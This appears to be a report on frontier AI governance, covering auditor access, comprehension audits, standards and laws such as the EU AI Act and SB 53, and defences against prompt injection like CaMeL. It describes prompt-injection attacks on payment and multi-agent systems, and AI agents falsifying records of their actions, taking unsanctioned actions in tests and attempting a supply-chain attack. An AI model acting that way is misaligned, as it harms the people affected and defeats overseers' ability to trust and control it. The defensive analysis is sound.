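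Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired researchers urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

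OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter about monitorability, remained committed to embedding outside assessors, and was finalising contracts with them.

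OpenAI didn't publish its evidence for the breach, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation without details, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A company may have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may have to keep the details private. But whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid the auditor or answer only the question asked.

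A simple partial remedy is for the company and the auditor to agree in writing, before an audit starts, on what staff may share, with whom and through which channel, and to promise that nobody will be punished for answers within those limits. Employees who are unsure could then check beforehand whether they may share something, and the company could point to a specific rule if someone broke it. Employees who want to report something outside the agreed scope would still need legal protection.

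### Comprehension audits

Even willing employees can't explain work they don't understand, and AI now does much of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a piece of research when it does most of the task and a person supervises and approves the result, which the person can do without understanding it.

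In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor checks whether staff understand their own work. The auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. The staff responsible then explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No single person has to know everything, but somebody in the group must understand each important part.

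The group needs to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out. It also needs to know the main results and their analysis well. It doesn't have to explain what inside the model causes its behavior, because nobody in the field can do that reliably.

If the group fails, it must stop developing that contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the group can explain the work. The group can appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues know of no other published scheme for frontier AI that makes human understanding a condition for continuing.

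Auditors can't check every contribution, so they would take samples. If nobody understands one contribution in five, auditing 14 contributions at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96). If the share is one in a hundred, a similar chance requires about 300 audits. Sampling can therefore detect a general decline in understanding, but it is likely to miss the one neglected change that causes an accident. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to help, because people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for a decision.

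The evidence for the problem is better than the evidence for this solution. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This suggests reviewers paid less attention, though the code could also have had fewer obvious faults. In randomised experiments the paper cites, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well. Neither result shows that a comprehension audit would make a model safer.

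Of the three questions about controls, a comprehension audit addresses whether a control is operating, in this case human review. Many developers rely on a person's approval as a safeguard, but a log can record that someone clicked "approve" even if they didn't know what they were approving. The audit doesn't establish that the approved work is safe, because a team could explain every step of its training process correctly and still not know that an attacker had planted a backdoor in the data.

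## Writing standards and laws

Auditors need criteria, but hardly any of the criteria for frontier AI come from an agreed standard. Standards bodies and legislators have been trying to supply such criteria since 2023, at very different speeds. Thirteen experts wrote a European code for developers of general-purpose models in a little over nine months. A European committee had started earlier on standards for uses such as screening job applicants, but it missed its deadline, and legislators then postponed the duties that its standards were meant to support.

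### How a standard is made

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country has one member, usually its national standards body. A member proposes a subject, and a committee votes on whether to take it up. Experts write a draft and revise it until the committee is broadly content. The national members then have twelve weeks to vote and comment, and the experts have to deal with every comment. If the experts make significant changes, the members vote again over eight weeks before ISO publishes the standard. ISO estimates that the process usually takes about three years.

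The two votes take only 20 weeks of that. Much of the rest goes into reaching *consensus*, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantive point. One important group can therefore hold up a text by continuing to object, even if most of the others support it.

Suppose a committee wants to standardize the hotel company's rule that the assistant must ask the user before it sends a message. A company that sells fully automatic assistants objects that its customers don't want to be asked. A consumer group rejects an exception for automatic products because those worry it most. A developer says that its next model won't need the rule, and a deployer doubts it. After several meetings, everyone accepts "appropriate user oversight of consequential actions". That wording may still be right in ten years, but it is too vague for an engineer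 to implement.

The meetings are useful. Somebody may point out that the button doesn't work for blind users, or that attackers can get around it with a web address. Companies are also more likely to adopt a text they helped to write. But the committee has spent time and given up detail to agree on the text.

### NIST's overlays after fifteen months

NIST publishes drafts of its guidelines, invites comments and then decides on the wording itself, without needing consensus. Its project to adapt SP 800-53 to AI should therefore move faster than an ISO committee.

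The project grew out of a workshop whose participants wanted practical guidelines based on documents they already used. On 14 August 2025, NIST published a concept paper that proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. It also opened a discussion channel to anyone who wanted to help. NIST released the annotated outline for predictive AI on 8 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the first public draft.

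The next dated announcement on NIST's project page, from 20 October, only gives the project's new name. By 2 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the concept paper, the page listed no public draft of any overlay, and the other four uses had no outline.

A lot of work remains even for predictive AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified", but the January outline was far from that.

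The project page gives no reason for the gap. It may be partly that the source material is unsettled. NIST plans to draw on three of its other publications, and the one on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models is listed as a draft. NIST also began with predictive AI, which security staff have known for years and on which agreement is presumably easiest. Agents are harder because researchers are still learning what they do in groups, and after July 2026 companies also need the most help with agents.

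NIST can work quickly when a text leaves the details to its readers, as the October practices on AI incidents did. An overlay is supposed to fill in those details. Until one appears, a deployer can start from SP 800-53 but has to adapt the controls on its own.

### The European standards and the postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Many of these duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. *Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities must assume the company meets the corresponding duty unless they can show otherwise.

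In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects by 30 April 2025:

- risk management, data quality and record-keeping;
- transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- quality management and the procedures for checking that a system complies.

A joint committee, JTC 21, took on the work and missed the deadline. None of its drafts reached public enquiry until the end of October 2025, when the one on quality management did.

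The schedule was tight. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when the Commission requested the standards, and when the Act entered into force in August 2024, the committee had nine months left to write standards for the final text. The committee also couldn't adopt existing international standards as they were. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for which OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates, helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. The Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which are harder to specify in a technical document. A fair error rate for a hiring tool depends on what people think fairness requires, and a committee of engineers has no special authority on that. The same standards also have to work for exam marking, border control and medical devices, and the experts have to reach consensus on them.

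In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could be published without the usual final vote. This arguably removed one of the safeguards that give a standard its authority. Even on the faster plan, the standards were due only in the last quarter of 2026, after the main high-risk duties were supposed to begin on 2 August.

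In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a latest start date for each group of systems. Legislators kept the latest dates but dropped the link to the standards. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

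| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The missing standards explain much, but not all, of this delay. Companies could have complied with the Act directly, at more expense and with less certainty. The Act also allows the Commission to write *common specifications* when standards are late. That would have been quicker, though officials would have had to settle the technical disputes that held up the committee. There were also other pressures for delay, and the late standards gave everyone who wanted more time a respectable reason to ask for it. Several countries had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, large European companies had publicly asked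 for a two-year pause, and the Commission had promised to reduce the burden of its digital rules.

Because the dates are fixed, if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators postpone a second time. A company that waits for the standards before preparing is betting on another postponement if they are late.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the EU used a *code of practice* for them. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups could comment. Work began on 30 September 2024, and after three drafts the experts published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

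The Code was written faster mainly because the thirteen experts could decide. They had to listen to objections but could proceed even if someone sustained one. But the Code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard. A developer may use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, and under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until there is one. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance in some other way.

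The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Test methods in this field may become outdated in less than a year, so the requirements often don't name one. Developers must run model evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, technology and governance, ahead of ordinary good practice.

SWE-bench Verified shows why this was wise. In July 2025, it was a natural choice for a test of programming ability, but by July 2026 OpenAI no longer recommended either it or its successor. A code that named either test would have obliged developers to keep reporting a misleading number. The "state of the art" requirement instead obliges them to change tests when the field does.

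Another difficulty with the phrase is that somebody has to establish what the state of the art was on the day of the test. For frontier models, the few companies the Code is supposed to bind hold much of that knowledge, and they don't publish all of it. A regulator who thinks a developer's evaluation was second-rate needs to know about a better one. Sometimes there is no good method. The best available way of dealing with evaluation awareness, for instance, may satisfy the Code and still leave a test unreliable.

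Public guidance on good testing makes such disputes easier to settle. In July 2026, a network of government institutes from ten members, including the EU, the United States and Japan, completed its first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Regulators can cite it as a minimum standard, though none of the institutes can impose it on a company. They can't use it to identify the most advanced practice, because a document that ten institutes can agree on will usually describe what is already familiar.

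Proposals such as the Code build on both general risk management standards and companies' own safety policies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that these proposals often leave unstated how the two relate. An auditor who finds that a company's policy conflicts with a standard then has to guess which takes precedence.

### California's SB 53

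California's legislators left more of the writing to the companies. In 2024, they passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts to work out a framework for regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed. It passed its first state Senate vote by 37 to 0 and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

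Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn such voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies have to:

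- publish a framework that explains, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and use of outside assessors;
- follow it, and publish any significant change within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report with each new frontier model;
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law's transparency measures "evidence-generating" because officials can use what companies disclose to write better rules later.

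*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods, and uses their disclosures to give policymakers the knowledge they lack. The report supports the law but warns that much depends on choices California still has to make, particularly which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents.

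The law's coverage depends on two control parameters, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, which legislators wrote into the statute. A company that builds a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the law. A state department has to recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the legislature may not. NIST, by contrast, can change a number in an overlay without a vote.

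The level of detail matters even more because the law requires a company to follow the framework it wrote. Suppose one developer writes "We monitor our AI agents appropriately", and another writes "A monitor reads every action of every agent that uses tools, in training and in use". If an unmonitored agent escapes during training, only the second developer has clearly broken its framework. The more careful company takes more legal risk, so lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer sentence. A company can also withdraw an inconvenient promise, as Anthropic did with the pause pledge in its policy, as long as it publishes the new text and explains the change. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by publishing examples of what it considers enough detail.

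It's unclear whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. The law's definition of an incident covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The part about deception might apply, since some agents falsified records of their actions, but a company could argue for months about how much the risk had risen. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the state asks for much more, though, the Office of Emergency Services will need people who can tell an important report from a routine one. One of the co-authors has since gone to work at that office, and another has joined Anthropic.

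Verification is the weakest part of the "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. That criticism has held up well. The dismissals at OpenAI have probably discouraged potential whistleblowers, and the Carnegie report still lists a stronger system of outside evaluation among California's needs. Illinois, which followed California's model, has added a yearly audit.

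Reason Foundation has the opposite concern, that the state will receive too many reports. Large developers send it a summary of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk every quarter, even if nothing has changed. If nobody analyses and shares these summaries, the important ones will be hard to find among those with nothing new.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

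The remaining differences are mostly in reporting deadlines and supervision. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee companies, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A dedicated office could in time develop the expertise to question what a framework contains, while a prosecutor who handles one AI case a year will find that difficult. Otherwise, New York also relies on the company's own framework, and vague frameworks cause the same trouble there.

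The ban that New York dropped would have been hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk. But a court could have enforced it against a company that followed a bad framework perfectly.

### Method, result or process

The authors of these texts chose between three ways of writing a requirement. They can prescribe a method, set a result, or require a process. For the risk that a web page misdirects the hotel assistant, the three might look like this:

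| Requirement | Example | How it goes out of date | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | "After reading an outside page, the assistant must get the user's approval before it sends any message." | Attackers find another route, or engineers find a better defence | Comply to the letter, with a button that users press without reading |
| Result | "Attackers may obtain private data in no more than one in 1,000 attempts." | The test stops resembling real attacks | Choose weak attackers or an easy test |
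| Process | "The company must assess how outside text could misdirect the assistant, choose measures, and review them after every change of model." | Slowly, if at all | Write a thorough document and change nothing |

Rules that prescribe specific methods usually become outdated fastest. If an official in 2025 had required separate classifiers for a model's inputs and outputs, as in Anthropic's first published design, the rule would have hindered a version that came a year later and needed much less compute. New attacks can also make a prescribed method outdated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *Updates on AISI's work* an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

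Some methods, such as the approval button and a physical limit on how fast data can leave a building, last much longer because they don't depend on how the model works. Legislators can prescribe these more safely than methods that rely on a particular model's behaviour. Methods are also the easiest requirements to inspect, which makes them attractive to a small company that wants to know what to do.

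A rule that requires a result lets the company choose how to reach it, but the result is hard to measure. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attacks that all fail to support a success rate below one in 1,000. That rate also rises with the attacker's budget, as the tests with swarms of AI agents showed. Officials would therefore have to specify the budget and a test method, and that method can go out of date. AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more compute during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast AI appears to be advancing. A budget that seemed generous when officials wrote the rule could make next year's models look safer than they are.

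Process requirements go out of date most slowly because they don't name a specific defence or test. They are also the easiest to evade, since a company can follow the whole process and still choose bad measures. SB 53 and the European Code both consist mostly of process requirements, although the term "state of the art" makes the Code stricter by comparing a company's choices with the best that others can do.

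A sensible rule can combine all three. A statute could require the process and state the required result in general terms, while an agency keeps a list of acceptable methods that it can revise within weeks. Companies could comply easily by using a listed method, or they could prove that their own works at least as well. Harmonised standards play roughly this role under the AI Act, but they take years to revise, so the list should be written by a body that can work faster.

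### Best practice before standards

The British government wants the AI Security Institute (AISI) to help develop standards. On 12 October 2026, three weeks after the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers need most urgently. The institute argues that progress in AI has overtaken several of the practices used to manage its risks. It is especially concerned with the period before release, since risks now emerge while a developer is still building a model. Many older safety measures, including pre-release tests and classifiers on products, come too late to address these risks.

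AISI had learned this partly from its own testing. During one of its routine cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). In October, AISI described how it had tightened security for its tests and what it still had to do. It had also spent part of the year attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to find out what those monitors miss. Because AISI has had to contain agents itself, it is in a better position to advise on containment than a committee with no direct experience of it.

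The institute plans to develop best practice with companies and technical bodies such as CAISSI rather than impose requirements, and expects that the results could later inform formal standards. This order makes sense because the methods are so new. A committee that standardised agent containment today would probably choose measures that the next model could defeat, and would then need years to correct them, while AISI can revise a web page in an afternoon. Once a practice has worked at several companies and across a few generations of models, it is stable enough for a standards body to agree on.

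There is a precedent for voluntary guidance being followed by binding rules. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies and, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, listed practices those policies might include. It intended the document as a reference, with no legal force. Companies made their promises in Seoul six months later, and by the end of September 2025 both the European Code and SB 53 required developers to have safety frameworks. Moving from a voluntary list to binding rules took less than two years, which is faster than most ISO standards are developed. It is hard to say how much the British document contributed, because some companies already had their own policies.

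AISI's advice may acquire some legal weight without a British law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Few of those documents are specific, so a company can currently answer with little risk of being contradicted. If the main developers endorse a set of practices for containing agents, a company that leaves them out will have to explain the omission under SB 53.

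But the developers first have to cooperate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes are well placed to help write standards because they combine technical staff with international contacts and the authority to bring people together. The institutes don't necessarily have power over companies, however. Britain's AISI can't compel a company to share a model. Its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that this access has been under threat. An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has a reason not to recommend anything they would strongly dislike.

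The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would give the state more power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reports, a power to stop dangerous activity, and enforceable containment during training and internal use. Best practice can't fill most of these gaps, because they concern what happens when a company refuses. Law and best practice fit together best on containment. Parliament could require developers to keep agents inside the limits they have set and give a regulator the power to check, while AISI updates its advice on how to do it.

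## What organisations that deploy AI do with the research

A few developers train the frontier models, but the banks, hospitals, utilities and software firms that deploy them decide what the models may do with money, patient records, power lines and code. Most deployers rent a model through an API, so they can't examine its weights or training data, and the supplier may change the model or its filters without telling them. If poisoned training data had given the model a backdoor, a bank using it would have almost no way to find out.

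Deployers control nearly everything around the model, including the data it receives, the tools it can use, the permissions those tools have, the actions that need a person's approval, and what the logs record. A hospital can let an assistant draft notes but not change prescriptions. A utility can let one recommend switching actions but not carry them out, and a software firm can let one write code but not publish it.

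A deployer can also ask its supplier about what it can't see, although standard supplier questionnaires leave most of this out. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests asking how the supplier manages versions of open-source models, what it does when a model produces harmful output, and whether it documents the model's limitations. The answers are only the supplier's claims, but the deployer can write them into the contract.

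Staff can bypass all of these arrangements. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with debugging. A company's controls on its official assistant don't cover tools it doesn't know its staff are using.

### Four gaps between research and practice

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on AI security in critical infrastructure and asked why sound ideas often fail to become working safeguards. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge".) Their example is an electricity-grid operator that uses a supplier's assistant to diagnose faults. The assistant reads engineering manuals, incident records and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which a tired operator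 accepts. Four of the gaps that the review identifies are easy to see in this scenario:

- **Visibility.** Researchers can usually inspect the data and models they test. The grid operator can't check where the supplier's documents came from or what changed in the latest model update.
- **Scope.** Researchers usually test one system with clear boundaries. On the grid, the switching action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same false information. A test of the assistant alone would end with its recommendation.
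- **Principle to procedure.** Guidance asks for "human oversight". It doesn't tell the control room who may overrule the assistant, how to take it out of service while the grid keeps running, or how to return to last week's version.
- **Framework to accountability.** The operator follows separate frameworks for cybersecurity, safety, purchasing and AI, which use different terms and divide responsibility differently. After the accident, the supplier and the operator may each believe that the other was supposed to approve the document update.

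The scenario is hypothetical, and Thapa and colleagues say their review describes how such failures happen, not how common they are. Their most practical suggestion is to measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour until staff have contained it. Researchers mostly report how accurate a detector is. But if a detector raises an alarm in two seconds and control room staff need 40 minutes to find someone authorised to switch the assistant off, the grid is at risk for 40 minutes.

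### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose the hotel company from the earlier examples builds a second agent for its accounts department. The agent reads the department's email and can send money from the company's bank account. An attacker emails an invoice containing a hidden instruction to make an extra payment to the attacker's account. This is also prompt injection, but here the attacker gets money rather than a copy of an invoice.

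*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of the field, had found 41 papers on defences by October 2025. Many defences try to stop the model from obeying the hidden text. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside material. Deployers can have a second model delete suspicious passages, mark outside text so it stands out, or repeat the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such defences generally depend on learned behaviour, so they offer no guarantees. In the tests described earlier, attackers who adapted to these defences often got through.

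Invoices are also difficult for filters. An honest supplier's email might say "Please pay $1,840 to the account below by Friday", which is an instruction from outside the organisation. A filter that removed every instruction would remove the invoice too, so it has to distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones, and an attacker can get past it by imitating a legitimate one.

Researchers have therefore put more effort into limiting what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats *least privilege*, the old security rule of giving each program only the access it needs, as the basic design rule for agents. An agent should also lose permissions once it finishes its task.

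Using one agent to read and another to act can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) started with 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent. After the separation, only 2 of them (0.31 percent) still worked. When the designers kept one agent and only put the outside text into a fixed format, 14 percent worked. These were existing attacks on a small model, so the result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the separation could achieve.

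### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a stricter version of this separation. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it consists of two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter.

1. The *privileged* model sees the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, make one payment.
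2. The interpreter runs this program and fetches the email.
3. The *quarantined* model reads the email and extracts the two values. It has no access to any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin, checks the company's rules, and makes the payment if the rules allow it.

Hidden instructions to make a second payment have no effect, because the model that reads them can't make payments and a separate model wrote the program without access to them.

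But the attacker can more easily put a false account number in the email. The quarantined model extracts it correctly, and the agent pays the attacker without departing from its plan. The rules in step 4 are meant to prevent this, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) mentions an altered recipient address as the kind of change they can block. Here, the company has to write its own rule refusing any payment whose account number came from an email, because CaMeL can't determine that the supplier register is more trustworthy than the inbox.

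Attackers can also influence choices that the plan leaves open. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices immediately and hold the others for review, an attacker will mark an invoice as urgent.

### Protected agents that weren't safe together

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL isn't enough to stop prompt injection. In one experiment, an attacker hid an instruction in a database. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The coordinating agent copied the database text, including the hidden instruction, into its request. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sent the applicants' details to the attacker's address.

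The hotel company would have the same problem if its email agent wrote "Please pay the following" to its payment agent and pasted in text from the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, a version in which agents pass instructions and outside data through separate channels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains outside data.

They tested the designs on five models, using attacks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. They measured how much the designs reduced task completion on a separate set of 112 industrial asset-management tasks, with another model judging the results.

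| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Change in completed tasks, all five models | Change in completed tasks, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 percentage points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | about −25 points | about −14 points |

Models varied widely around the average attack rate. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Going by this test alone, a company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks without preventing any more attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and participants in the public contest described earlier found attacks that worked on every frontier model they tried. The experiments also left out the company-specific rules, so the 0.0 percent result provides little evidence about false account numbers.

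Most of the lost tasks failed because a CaMeL agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a reference to a contract in an invoice can read the contract. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what happens to unfinished tasks. If the payment agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and completes 134 fewer because of CaMeL, a clerk who needs six minutes for each will spend about 13 more hours on them. That is a modest amount of extra work to protect a bank account. The actual loss may be smaller, because paying an invoice is more predictable than most of the tasks in the test. CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival design, but a supplier won't notice if a payment takes another minute.

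A software firm's debugging agent is a harder case, because it must constantly check results and change course. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser design for such work. One agent reads the outside material and sends short hints to another, which can act but never sees the material. Attackers currently seem to need long texts to fool the strongest models, so a short hint leaves them little room. Future attacks may need less text, and the design is poorly suited to payments because a false account number fits easily into a short hint.

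The benefit of these designs also depends on how a company fits them into its systems. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control and a permission system called Progent to agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with task-completion data. A defence that changed the model itself did help. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations. One likely reason for the poor result is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent with permission to use it is hardly restricted. A payment tool with fields for a supplier and an amount is much easier to restrict.

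### Five controls for the payment agent

The hotel company can turn this research into controls without installing CaMeL. The values in italics are control parameters, which the company would set according to its size and how much loss it can tolerate.

| Control | Evidence that it is operating | Test of whether it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that reads email can't make payments. It passes on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, in fixed fields. | Current permissions of both agents, taken from the email and banking systems | Send emails with hidden instructions and look for payments that nobody requested |
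| Account numbers come only from the supplier register, which no agent can edit. | A sample of payments that match the register | Send invoices with false account numbers |
| A person approves every payment above *$1,000* and every first payment to a supplier, and sees the original invoice next to the payment details. | Approval records, with the time each decision took | Plant false invoices among real ones and count how many the staff approve |
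| The bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than *$5,000 a day*. | The bank's confirmation of the limit | Try to exceed the limit |
| Logs record every email read, tool used and approval given. Staff can withdraw the agent's access within *15 minutes*. | A payment picked at random, which staff can reconstruct from the logs | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

The separate agents and fixed fields come from the research on prompt injection. The register, second approver and daily limit are much older than AI, and accountants would also want them for a human clerk.

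The daily limit is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the model. If every other control failed and staff took two days to notice, the company would lose at most $10,000. The company can calculate that figure without testing the model, and a new version of the model won't change it.

A dishonest supplier that is already in the register could still invoice the company for $900 of towels it never delivered. That would fool a busy clerk as well, so the company should compare invoices with its orders whether a person or an agent pays them.

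### The catalogues that deployers use

A company's security team will probably start with a catalogue of controls or threats before it reads any research on agents. One of the largest is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The first version extended an older catalogue for cloud computing and had 243 control objectives. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 in 18 domains, with supporting material for assessments and audits, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

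Many of these controls are sensible, but they are hard to trace back to an experiment. For example, one requires independent assessments at least once a year. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) refers to ISO standards and the alliance's own framework in its guidance on this control, but not to any study of what such assessments achieve. Its guidance on the other audit controls also refers to standards, laws and frameworks. That guidance does tell companies to update their process for correcting faults in response to "advances in AI safety research", but it doesn't name any.

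A deployer can't find out from the catalogue what it would lose by checking its supplier every two years instead. A control can still be right without an experiment to support it, and independent checks have a long record in other fields.

The Cloud Security Alliance plans to test some of its controls. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an annex to the matrix, with validation protocols due by the end of 2026 and pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. Companies that adopt version 1.1 before then will be using it without those results.

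The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes top-ten lists of risks for applications built on language models and for AI agents. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the list for language models condenses thousands of vulnerability reports. These reports are good evidence that the risks are real, but they don't show that the recommended remedies work. The coalition adds that OWASP wrote its guidance for application-security teams, who may have little experience with changing model versions.

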